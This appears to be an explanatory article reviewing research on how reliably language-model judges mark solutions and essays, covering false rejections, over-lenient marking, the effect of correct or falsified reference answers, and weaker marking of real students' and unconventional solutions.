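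Real judges are less mechanical than this. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. A judge that only compared each solver's answers with its own would have caught nearly all the wrong solutions from both, unless the two Qwen models made the same mistakes very often. Qwen2.5-72B probably often followed the solver's argument and found it convincing. In the published examples, weak solvers contradict themselves, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

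Better solvers were also not always better judges. In one band of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%. Yet balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected, was about 70% for both. One of the reworded prompts told the judge to solve the problem first and mark against its own solution. Because this required judges to do what they already tended to do, it is hardly surprising that correct solutions to hard problems still fared worse.

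### Right answers that may deserve to fail

The experiment counts a rejection as false if the solution's final answer matches the key, but the judges were instructed to look for any mistakes in the response. A judge that rejects a right answer because the argument for it is nonsense has arguably followed its instructions, yet the experiment would still count that as a false rejection.

Right answers reached by guessing should be more common on hard questions. Suppose a solver faces three options, knows the answer in 10% of its attempts and guesses in the rest. It will be right 40% of the time, and three quarters of those right answers will be guesses. If it knows the answer in 90% of attempts, guesses make up less than 4% of its right answers. A judge that spotted bad arguments perfectly would therefore seem to reject more correct solutions as questions got harder. Guessing can't fully explain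 the trend, though, because it also appeared on mathematics problems with open answers, where guessing rarely works.

A second published case raises a different doubt. The question gives four premises: some mammals have teeth, platypuses have no teeth, platypuses are mammals, and humans have teeth. It asks whether one can infer that platypuses are reptiles. The permitted answers are "yes", "no" and "uncertain", and the key is "uncertain" because the premises don't state that a mammal cannot be a reptile. Llama-3.1-8B gave that answer. Qwen2.5-72B called Llama's reasoning mostly correct but rejected the answer, saying it should be "no".

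According to the key, that is a false rejection. But "no" is also a natural reply to "can this be inferred?", and anyone who knows what a mammal is would be tempted to give it. Only about 12% of attempts matched the key, and the wording may well be one reason. A low success rate can mean that a question is hard, that it is badly worded, or that its key is wrong, so defective questions will tend to end up in the hardest group, much as they did in Humanity's Last Exam.

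One of the team's checks makes it less likely that bad keys produced the whole trend. They had Qwen2.5-3B answer each question eight times and measured how widely its answers scattered:

$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log 8}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the eight attempts that gave answer $j$. The score is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when all eight differ. It doesn't use the key, so if the key is wrong but the model consistently gives the true answer, the question counts as easy. Judges still accepted fewer correct solutions to questions this measure classed as hard.

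### Questions the judge could not answer

If a judge rejects correct answers because it can't find them itself, it should grade much less accurately on questions it answers incorrectly. Krumdick and colleagues tested this against human judgments of which responses were correct. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The team added the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench after correcting their reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses.

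One of the finance questions is how a telephone lease affects Abigail's accounts for 2023. She leases the telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. Accounting rules make an exception for low-value items, which lets her spread the cost evenly over the lease. The total of $21,000 comes to $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months to December. She has paid $3,000, so she records the other $4,875 as an expense she still owes. A judge that doesn't apply the exception might fail this correct answer for not showing the lease on the balance sheet as an asset and a debt.

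Three experts marked each response and failed it if any part was wrong. The team discarded the 14% of responses that received no clear verdict. Five of the six models then judged the rest, each taking a majority vote over five attempts. The table gives each model's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly: no reference | Same questions: human reference | Questions it had answered wrongly: no reference | Same questions: human reference |
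|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge was close to chance on the questions it had answered wrongly. Letting a judge write its own reference first made little difference. With a human reference, agreement on those questions rose to between 0.56 and 0.81, and for three of the five judges it was higher than on the questions they had answered correctly. So the judges had trouble because they didn't know the answers, not because the responses were unusually hard to mark.

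Judges rejected some correct responses and accepted some wrong ones, and a human-written reference reduced both kinds of error. Judges were more lenient towards their own wrong responses than towards other models', especially without a reference or with one they had written themselves. This makes sense, since a model that makes a mistake when answering is likely to accept the same mistake when judging.

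When the team edited the human-written references to make them wrong, judges' errors shifted towards rejection. They accepted few wrong responses but rejected many correct ones. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement fell from 0.46 without a reference to 0.21 with a false one. With a reference copied from an unrelated question, it was 0.50. References that GPT-4o had written and people had verified worked nearly as well as human-written ones (0.61 against 0.69), so the correctness of the reference matters most. Verification still takes a lot of work, and it is impossible for questions that nobody has solved, which need other methods.

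Using a reference answer also means assuming that there is one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.919 for a judge with the reference answer, compared with 0.645 for the same judge with neither the answer nor background information. But when the task was to find errors in summaries, which people can write in many acceptable ways, a reference seemed to make the judge flag more sentences that contained no error. The increase was small enough to be due to chance under one of the two scoring methods.

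All the judges in the Krumdick study also date from 2024. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested a recent judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a certain type of device is, and computed every answer from a database of 45,441 experimental records. Six systems built on a small open model produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

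With the answer key, Opus 5.5 rejected 2.3% of the correct answers and accepted 0.1% of the wrong ones. Without it, the model rejected 30.7% of the correct answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones. Passages from the scientific literature did not help, and false rejections rose slightly to 33.2%. A judge can't check the median of hundreds of measurements from eight passages of text. Unlike a tricky probability problem, this task is hard because the judge lacks data, which better reasoning would not supply. Still, a strong recent model can reject nearly a third of correct answers when it has no way of working them out.

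### Judges that accept too much

Several studies report the opposite problem. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to credit wrong answers when they had no reference. In some settings, adding the reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts, and the new verdicts generally agreed with human markers. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, describes judges that accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught under 25% of wrong ones. The pattern extends to rating scales. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), scores from 12 judges clustered near the top.

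The most detailed evidence comes from Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Each judge marked the same answers twice, once with only the final answer visible and once with the solver's full reasoning. One test used 70 correct and 70 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (of 70): answer only → with reasoning | Correct answers rejected (of 70): answer only → with reasoning |
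|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37 → 59 | 8 → 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 → 61 | 4 → 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52 → 49 | 14 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 → 61 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 → 6 | 5 → 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 → 38 | 2 → 15 |

Once the two Qwen judges were shown the reasoning, they accepted every correct answer and more than four fifths of the wrong ones. Their false-rejection rate was zero, but they were almost useless as judges. GPT-4o did much better here, but on short factual questions answered by DeepSeek-V3.1, it accepted 17% of the wrong answers when shown only the answer and 87% when also shown DeepSeek's reasoning.

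The design probably accounts for some of this leniency. Tu and colleagues asked the judge for a verdict without written reasoning, whereas Zhou's judges wrote an explanation first. A judge that never works out its own answer can't reject a solution for disagreeing with it, and can only go by how plausible the solution looks.

Even so, one strong judge in the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected about half of Qwen3-14B's correct answers on GSM8K, a set of easy, school-level word problems, whether or not it saw the reasoning. Qwen3-14B had answered 94% of the problems correctly. The instructions may have encouraged these rejections. They told judges to reply "certain" if they were sure and "uncertain" if not, and the study counted "uncertain" as a rejection. A cautious model that had no chance to check the arithmetic might reasonably reply "uncertain".

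Evidence that judges accept too many wrong answers does not contradict the difficulty result, because the same judge can also reject many correct ones. Without the answer key, Qwen3-14B accepted 58.9% of the correct answers about solar cells and 45.7% of the wrong ones, so its verdict was a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

The two errors can also partly cancel out in the overall success rate. Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected about 280 of those answers and wrongly accepted about 400, so it estimated a success rate of 23.0%, close to the true 20.4%. It rejected 30.7% of the correct answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones, but false acceptances were more numerous because four fifths of the answers were wrong. Anyone who mainly wants to keep bad answers out has good reason to worry more about leniency, while the 30.7% rate reported by Han and colleagues is more worrying for someone searching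 many attempts at a hard problem for the one that works.

### Difficult or merely unfamiliar?

These results do not establish that judges reject solutions for being unconventional. Zhou's team defined a hard problem as one that models rarely solve, so correct solutions to hard problems are rare by definition. They will usually differ from what the judge would have written, if only because the judge would usually have got the problem wrong. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between a judge that couldn't follow the mathematics and one that rejected the solution because its approach was unusual.

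The published cases favour the first explanation. The rejected solution to the coloured-balls problem used a conventional method, counting the favourable choices as the reference solution did, and reached the standard answer. The judge repeated the count but then got the probability wrong. However, two cases chosen for illustration are weak evidence.

A proper test would hold the question and the answer fixed and vary only the reasoning. Tu and colleagues did a crude version of this. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on short factual questions, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days and that adults typically have 206 bones. The answers did not change, and 44.8% of them were correct. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers before the insertion and 18.4% afterwards, so it then rejected at least 59% of the correct ones. DeepSeek-V3.1's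 acceptance rate fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. The effect on GPT-4o was much smaller when the same statements came at the end of the reasoning, where it still accepted 39.2% of the answers.

So strange-looking reasoning can lead an automated judge to mark a correct answer wrong even when the question is no harder than before. But a paragraph about bones and oceans looks more like a malfunction than an unconventional argument, and a human marker might also lose confidence in whatever followed. The valid but unusual solutions that real students sometimes write are a fairer test.

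## Marking physics exams with a correct, a false or no model solution

In the finance experiment, a falsified reference made judges reject correct answers, but each answer could only pass or fail. An exam answer can earn part of the marks, and the order of the candidates may matter as much as their marks. In 2026, physicists at Durham University tested five language models on this kind of marking: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. All five now have successors. The team also averaged the five models' marks for each answer into a "committee" mark.

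### The work and the marking conditions

Most of the evidence comes from 1,151 structured questions: 350 from GCSE papers (taken by pupils in England at about 16), 370 from A-Level papers (taken at about 18), and 431 from university textbooks. The team added 771 questions from Durham's own exams. Two early OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answered all these questions, and people marked their answers.

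The models also marked 275 short essays (55 scripts of five essays each) on physics and its history and philosophy, and 1,400 plots from a programming course. For the plots, the prompt described what each mark from 0 to 5 meant.

Each model marked every answer to the 1,151 structured questions under three conditions. In blind marking, it received only the question, the answer and the number of marks available. In the correct-solution condition, it also received the official solution, with instructions to mark by comparison and to "be strict about what earns credit". The false-solution condition used the same instructions, but with an official solution that the team had slightly altered to make it wrong. The models marked Durham's exam questions and the plots only under the blind condition.

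Anchored marking applied only to the essays. The prompt contained marking guidance and five specimen answers with their human marks.

### Close marks and the right order

Those five specimens had average human marks of 12.2, 13.0, 13.4, 13.6 and 14.2 out of 20. A marker who gave all of them 13 would be off by only 0.6 marks on average, but would not distinguish the best from the worst. Marks of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 would put them in the right order but would be 3.3 marks too low on average.

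For this reason the Durham team reported separately how close the model's marks were to the human marks and how similarly the two ranked the answers. The error below is the average gap between the model's mark and the human mark, as a percentage of the marks available. Rank agreement is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two markers put the answers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

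| Judge | Error: blind | Error: correct solution | Error: false solution | Rank agreement: blind | Rank agreement: correct solution | Rank agreement: false solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 8.6% | 38.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.7% | 6.7% | 25.1% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.4% | 7.1% | 21.6% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.6% | 10.8% | 36.4% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
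| Grok 4.1 | 11.6% | 10.2% | 38.5% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Committee | 13.1% | 8.5% | 31.7% | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

With the correct solution, every model's marks were closer to the human marks, and the ranking of answers agreed better with the human ranking. With the false solution, the error was about two to three times as large as with no solution, but rank agreement worsened less. Part of that agreement may come from some questions being worth more marks than others, since each question had only one answer.

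Durham's own exam questions were harder to mark. When marking blind, the models were off by 20% to 25% of the available marks, with rank agreement between 0.61 and 0.69. On the plots, the three models that accepted images ordered the students' totals very well, with rank agreement between 0.84 and 0.91. Gemini's average error was 4.2 marks out of 70, which is within the range of differences between pairs of human markers (2.4 to 5.2 marks).

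### Who loses marks to a false solution

The most useful figures for false rejections cover the 652 structured questions on which the human marker awarded full marks. No AI model awarded more than the maximum, so any error on these questions withheld marks from a correct answer. The committee withheld 7.9% of the marks with no model solution, 8.4% with the correct one and 47.4% with the false one.

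The correct solution therefore did not improve the marking of correct answers. It helped on the other 499 questions, where, by subtraction, the committee's error fell from about 20% to about 9%. The judge in the solar-cell study needed the answer key to recognise correct answers, but these models could presumably solve most school physics questions unaided.

The same subtraction gives an error of about 11% on the 499 questions with the false solution, lower than with no solution. A marker who compares a wrong answer with a different wrong answer still marks it wrong, so nearly all the harm from the false solution was to the marking of correct work.

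### Unanimous mistakes

The Durham team also looked for questions on which all five models reached the opposite verdict to the human marker. With the false solution, all five gave no marks to five fully correct answers because the answers differed from the reference. The questions were worth several marks and included multi-step calculations, derivations and the interpretation of data, so the models had correct working to assess. The prompt told them to credit an alternative method if it was clearly correct, but a model that treats the reference as correct is unlikely to accept a method that leads to a different result. The count is small partly because one more lenient model was enough to exclude a question.

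When marking blind, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human marker had given zero. One question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool that is 28.0 m long, 8.5 m wide and 1.8 m deep. GPT-3.5 answered 4,198,320 newtons, which is the weight of the water:

$$1000 \times 9.8 \times 1.8 \times (28.0 \times 8.5) \approx 4.2 \times 10^6 \text{ N}$$

The official answer is $2.8 \times 10^7$ N, which includes about $2.4 \times 10^7$ N from the air pressing down on the pool. GPT-3.5's arithmetic is correct and its answer looks reasonable. A marker has to notice the word "total" and decide that it includes the air.

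The correct solution reduced these unanimous acceptances from 13 to two, and one of the two is doubtful. It concerns the force on a cork 2 cm wide in a jug of wine. GPT-3.5's answer was within about 2% of the official 5,760 N, but that force on so small a cork would require a pressure of about 180 atmospheres. The question or its official answer may be wrong, rather than the models.

The five models unanimously rejected nine fully correct answers when marking blind and 12 when given the correct solution, an increase that could easily be chance. In one of the blind cases, the question was whether a 100.0 m soccer field or a 100.0-yard American football field is longer, and by how many yards. GPT-3.5 answered 9.361 yards, and all five models gave it zero, although the official answer of 9.4 is the same number rounded.

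Other rejected answers were rough estimates, such as how many books fit in a library, for which a wide range of values is reasonable. Some were sound explanations of a physical process, organised differently from how the models would have written them. Those explanations are the closest thing to unconventional reasoning in this study. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 presumably give fairly standard answers, so the test gives little evidence about inventive or muddled solutions by real students.

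### Do judges always defer to the reference?

Deliberately altering a model solution measures the harm that a false reference does, but not how often examiners supply one. Wrong references also occur by accident, as in Humanity's Last Exam.

The same group later tested a more natural kind of false reference in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Seven judges checked 50 sound physics solutions alongside an answer that the prompt called "known correct" but that was another model's wrong answer to the same question. The share of solutions in which they reported an error was 58 percentage points higher than when they had the true answer. In 165 of the 199 new false alarms, the judge blamed a specific, sound step in the middle of the solution rather than the conclusion. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the most accurate judge when no reference was given, but its rate of reported errors still rose by 66 points.

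Some judges do not always follow a false reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked 13 models whether each response was correct according to the reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts followed the reference 98.5% of the time when it was true, but only 49.8% of the time when it was an unrelated wrong answer of the same type. GPT-4o often rejected responses that agreed with the wrong reference, apparently because it relied on stored knowledge of the real answer. It followed plausible wrong references more often, 77.1% of the time.

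GPT-5 followed the unrelated answers 95.3% of the time and the plausible ones 98.1%. The false Durham solutions were also plausible, because they differed only slightly from the correct ones, and the models used there were newer than GPT-4o. Newer judges may follow a reference more closely, so their accuracy may depend more on whether the reference is correct.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce a judge's error with false model solutions either. When the Durham team told DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step, this error fell from 36.9% to 25.3%. But DeepSeek's dedicated reasoning model, which reasons at length without being told to, had an error of 39.1%.

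### Essays on which human markers disagree

On the essays, blind marking was much harsher than human marking. The models' average mark was 52.4 out of 100 and the human average was 66.3, which in a British university is the difference between a lower and an upper second-class mark. The models also differed widely in accuracy, with an average error of 9.6 marks for Grok and 25.1 for Gemini.

Marking guidance alone raised the models' average by only 1.2 marks. With both the guidance and the five specimens, the average rose to 64.0, and the committee's error fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2. Two human markers typically differed by 6.8 marks, so the models given specimens appeared to agree with the human average more closely than the human markers agreed with each other.

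But the models were no better at telling good essays from bad ones. The committee's rank agreement with the human average was 0.09 when blind, −0.04 with guidance and 0.03 with the specimens. No model did clearly better than chance in any condition. The specimens mainly gave the models a range of marks to aim for. Judging by how close the specimens' marks were, a marker who gave every script 66 without reading it would probably be off by only two or three marks.

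Even a meaningless number can pull a judge's scores towards it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told eight models that a text was a revision and showed them a low, randomly chosen "prior score". Seven of the eight gave lower scores than they did without this information. In a follow-up test, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the prior score reduced the effect.

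The human marks were a poor standard for ranking the essays. The average rank agreement between two human markers was 0.054, hardly better than the models' agreement. Two people marking the same script differed by 6.8, nearly the same as the difference of about 6.9 expected between two marks drawn at random from a bell curve with the same spread as the human marks.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, gives a way to work out how well any judge could do against such marks. It starts from their reliability, the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the essays. For a single Durham marker this was 0.035. There were 300 human marks for 60 scripts (the 55 and five more that supplied the specimens), or five per script, and averaging five marks raises the reliability to

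$$\frac{5 \times 0.035}{1 + 4 \times 0.035} \approx 0.15$$

The averaged marks have a reliability of 0.15, so even a perfect judge could expect a correlation with them of at most $\sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.39$. A judge exactly as reliable as one human marker (0.035) could expect only $\sqrt{0.035 \times 0.15} \approx 0.07$. The committee's blind result was 0.09 and Claude's was 0.15. With 55 scripts, differences this small could be due to chance, and the reliability of 0.035 is uncertain. Still, these figures are no evidence that the models ranked the essays worse than another human marker would have.

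The models were not marking at random either. DeepSeek-V3.2 put the essays in much the same order each time it marked them, with a rank agreement of about 0.8 between runs. That order could reflect the quality of the essays or a consistent bias, and the human marks are too noisy to show which.

The difference in severity is better established, because an average over 300 marks is fairly precise even when each mark is not. But it does not hold for essays in general. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university. ChatGPT generally gave higher marks than the human markers did, but it marked weak essays higher and strong ones lower.

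Models also rank essays much better when human markers agree. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models on 1,000 essays by American school pupils, which human markers had scored from 1 to 6. The markers agreed with each other at 0.745 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. The typical model had a rank agreement of 0.53 with the human scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 on the kappa measure, about as good as a second human marker, but this figure is imprecise because it comes from a sample of only 50 essays.

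Even there, the open-weight models undervalued the best work, giving an average of 4.0 to essays that human markers had given the top score of 6. The essays that most models marked down severely were mostly long, with a median of 674 words, about twice the usual length. But the human markers may have been too generous to long essays. Rangel and Davalos used 100 marked essays to convert word counts into scores, and these scores, based on word count alone, agreed with the human markers better than any of the 18 models did.

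## Solutions by real students and solutions by an unusual route

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in most of the Durham tests, and other models' work may be easier for language models to mark than a student's. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how four models marked high-school students' solutions with how they marked machine-written solutions to the same problems.

### Marking real exam scripts

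The students' work came from three sets of high-school mathematics exams in September and October 2025. The 14 problems covered trigonometry, sequences, derivatives and conic sections. Software transcribed the handwriting, and a language model translated it into English. The team checked the transcripts against the scans and removed answers where a transcription error might affect the mark. They kept 16 answers to each problem, or 224 in all.

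Experts marked every answer using a scheme that awards marks for each stage of the solution. A second expert re-marked 50 answers without seeing the first marks, giving 41 the same mark and differing on the rest by less than two marks. These human marks are therefore reliable enough to test a judge against, unlike those for the Durham essays.

For comparison, several language models, most of them small, wrote another 224 answers in the role of a high-school student, and experts marked these in the same way. The two sets were similar in quality, with 30% of the students' answers and 25% of the machine-written ones earning more than four fifths of the marks. The automated judges saw the problem, the answer, and a reference solution with the marking scheme, and reasoned in writing before giving a mark.

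| Judge | Same mark as the expert: students' answers | Same mark: machine-written answers | Two or more marks off: students' answers | Two or more marks off: machine-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

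No judge matched the expert's mark on student answers more than 38% of the time. All four judges did better on machine-written answers, and Gemini made less than half as many large errors on them. DeepSeek marked both kinds badly, and the five-point difference in large errors between the two could be due to chance.

Changing Gemini's instructions did not help. The rate of large errors on students' answers rose from 28.7% to 33.9% with an instruction to follow the student's reasoning to its end before marking, and to 34.8% with an instruction to verify each step first. Showing it two marked answers to the same problem lowered the rate only to 26.0%. Marked examples had helped much more with the Durham essays, where they mainly set the range of marks.

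### Too harsh or too lenient?

Mao and colleagues do not report how many of these errors were too harsh and how many too lenient. Their measures use only the size of the difference between two marks, so nobody can work out a false-rejection rate from them.

The evidence they do provide mostly suggests that Gemini was too lenient. They took the 64 student answers on which Gemini was off by two or more marks and sorted them by the cause of the disagreement. In 26 cases the cause was how heavily to penalise a mistake, with Gemini often giving credit for work that followed from it. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic that Gemini treated too lightly, and 18 involved skipped steps or non-standard presentation. No answers fell into the category for valid alternative methods.

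A language model did the first sorting, and its instructions described the first three categories as disagreements between a strict human and a lenient judge. This wording may have hidden some harsh verdicts, although experts later corrected the labels. The sorting also covered only Gemini, so the larger errors of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek could have a different pattern.

In all four cases the team published in detail, Gemini gave five to nine marks too many. In one, a student replaced $2\sin x\cos x$ with $2\sin 2x$ instead of $\sin 2x$ and used the wrong function for the rest of the problem. Gemini identified the mistake but still awarded 11 marks out of 14, while the expert awarded 2.

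Another of the four is less clear-cut. A sequence starts with $t$, and each later term is one more than three times the sum of all the terms before it, so $a_{n+1} = 3S_n + 1$. The first part asks which values of $t$ make the sequence geometric, meaning that each term is the same multiple of the one before. The student derived $S_{n+1} = 4S_n + 1$, assumed a geometric sequence with ratio $q$, and put in the standard formula for its sum:

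$$4a_1(1-q^n) + (1-q) = a_1(1-q^{n+1})$$

The student then wrote that solving this gives 1, and left the second part of the problem blank. The expert awarded 1 mark out of 14. Gemini awarded 7 and called the approach a valid alternative method. Mao and colleagues count this as a mistake because the student had not shown the required steps.

But the student's equation is correct. Leaving aside ratios of 0 and 1 (the sum formula doesn't apply to a ratio of 1), it holds for every $n$ only when $q = 4$ and $a_1 = 1$, which gives the sequence 1, 4, 16, 64 and the right answer, $t = 1$. The student left out the algebra, and an examiner following a strict scheme can reasonably deduct marks for that. Still, the human marker gave this unusual route very little credit, and another examiner might well have sided with Gemini.

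### How surprising a step is

Mao and colleagues suggest that judges struggle with students' work because it is unlike the text that models usually process. They tested this with a form of surprisal, which measures how improbable text is according to a language model. If the model gives a continuation the probability $p$, its surprisal is $-\log_2 p$ bits. Suppose a student has written "$2x = 10$, so", and a model gives a probability of 1/2 to "$x = 5$" and 1/64 to "$x^2 = 25$". The first has a surprisal of 1 bit and the second 6 bits, although both are true. A related measure, perplexity, is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token (a word or part of a word), so an average of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8.

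The team split the parts of each answer that had lost marks into steps and measured how well a small open model, Qwen3-8B, could predict each step from the ones before. Its perplexity was 90 on the students' steps and 17 on the machine-written ones. Qwen3-8B had written some of the machine answers itself, which would make them easier for it to predict, but a Llama model also had higher perplexity on the students' steps, though the gap was smaller (25 against 11).

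The students' mistakes were also more varied. This is partly to be expected from the design, because sixteen different students answered each problem, while most of the models answered it two or three times each. A model is likely to repeat some of its mistakes when it attempts the same problem again.

So students' reasoning does seem harder for language models to predict, at least where it goes wrong. It is unclear whether this causes bad marking, because the measurements leave out every step that earned full marks, including any correct but unconventional ones. They also compare students as a group with machines as a group, so they don't show that judges made more errors on the less predictable answers.

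Mao and colleagues then had a language model rewrite 72 students' answers in the style of a textbook, keeping the reasoning and any mistakes. Gemini's mark had differed from the expert's by at least two on all of these answers. After the rewrite, it was still at least two marks off on 64 of them and matched the expert's exactly on only two. The team concludes that the difficulty lies in the reasoning, not its presentation.

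This experiment can't show whether judges would do better with more familiar text, because the rewriting made the students' steps less predictable. Qwen3-8B's perplexity on them rose from 90 to 261. Also, if most of Gemini's errors were lenient, neater wording was unlikely to fix them, since a judge that gives credit for a missing step will probably still do so when the rest of the answer is better written.

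### Is student work just messier?

A simpler explanation for the gap is that students write messier solutions. They skip steps and leave sentences unfinished, while the prompt for the machine-written answers required numbered parts and clear step-by-step reasoning. Only the students' work was transcribed and translated, so any remaining errors from those stages affected only their solutions.

Other studies confirm that correct work can lose marks for being messy. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a language model marking university quizzes sometimes identified a solution as valid but still deducted points for disorganised or non-standard presentation. In other cases, the software misread the boxed final answer, so a correct response appeared wrong.

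The same thing happens with solutions written by AI models. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an olympiad solution by DeepSeek's R1 model that began with wrong equations, then started again and reached a valid proof. The automated grader penalised the abandoned beginning. In a geometry solution by OpenAI's o3, the grader treated long stretches of the argument as unproved because of one mislabelled point before them.

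Rewriting the students' answers tidied their layout and wording, so messy presentation is probably not the main problem in *RealMath-Eval*. But the rewriting model was told not to add missing steps, and it could not correct misread symbols because it saw only the transcript. Incomplete working and transcription errors could still account for much of the gap between students and machines.

### One problem, two routes

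*Ask-Before-Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares two tidy solutions to each of 200 word problems from GSM8K, which rules out messiness as the reason a judge marks one wrong. Only the reasoning changes between the two solutions, so the experiment comes close to the test missing from Zhou's difficulty study.

Models tended to reword the old solution when simply asked for another one. The team therefore had GPT-4o condense each standard solution into a single arithmetic expression, rearrange the expression without changing its value, and write a new solution that followed the brackets of the new expression. They calculated each expression's value and discarded any that gave a wrong answer. They made three alternatives for each problem, and a graduate student in education chose the best.

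In one of the problems, 100 people vote. Candidate A gets 20% of the votes, B gets 50% more votes than A, and C gets the rest. The conventional solution counts votes: A has 20, B has 10 more than that, or 30, and so C has 100 − 50 = 50. As one expression, this is

$$100 - \big(100 \times 0.2 + (100 \times 0.2 + 100 \times 0.2 \times 0.5)\big) = 50$$

Taking out the factor of 100 gives

$$100 \times \big(1 - (0.2 + 0.2 \times (1 + 0.5))\big) = 50$$

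The alternative solution therefore works with fractions of the vote until the last step. B has 1.5 times A's share, or 0.3, so A and B together have 0.5. C has the other 0.5, which is 50 votes.

The judges had to label each step as correct or name the type of mistake in it. They marked each correct solution and four faulty versions of it, made by introducing errors such as a miscalculation or a missing step. A judge scored a point for identifying both the faulty step and the type of error, or for marking every step of a correct solution as correct. The instructions said that a problem can have several valid solutions and that judges should accept any reasonable one.

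Across ten models from 2024, accuracy averaged about seven points lower on the alternative solutions, and nine of the ten did worse on them. The table gives the results for the five larger models, with and without a reference solution.

| Judge | Conventional solutions: no reference | Alternative solutions: no reference | Conventional solutions: conventional reference | Alternative solutions: conventional reference | Alternative solutions: matching reference |
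|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.9% | 43.4% | 75.5% | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.9% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 59.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.2% | 55.6% | 85.3% | 67.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.3% | 37.2% | 77.5% | 48.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.3% | 38.8% | 59.3% | 43.5% | 60.8% |

Messy work can't explain these gaps, since the alternatives were orderly, typed and complete. But the gaps are in accuracy over all solutions, only a fifth of which were correct, so they don't show the difference in false-rejection rates. The seven points could come entirely from errors that judges missed or misnamed in the alternative solutions. If the judges instead did equally well on faulty solutions of both kinds, they rejected about 35 more of every 100 correct alternative solutions than of correct conventional ones.

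At least some were false rejections. In a published example, a merchant can buy \$5,000 of jewelry, which should rise by 2.5%, or \$8,000 of electronic gadgets, which should rise by 1.2%. The usual method is to compare the two profits, \$125 and \$96. The alternative solution calculates how much the gadgets would have to rise to match the jewelry:

$$\frac{5000 \times 2.5\%}{8000} \approx 1.56\%$$

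Since 1.2% is less than 1.56%, the merchant should buy the jewelry and make \$125. GPT-4o labelled the first two steps as calculation errors and then accepted the conclusion. Both steps are right, and the second contains no calculation, only the observation that 1.56% is more than 1.2%. GPT-4o could follow the problem, since it marked every step of the usual solution as correct, so this is one of the clearest examples of a judge rejecting a valid argument because of its route.

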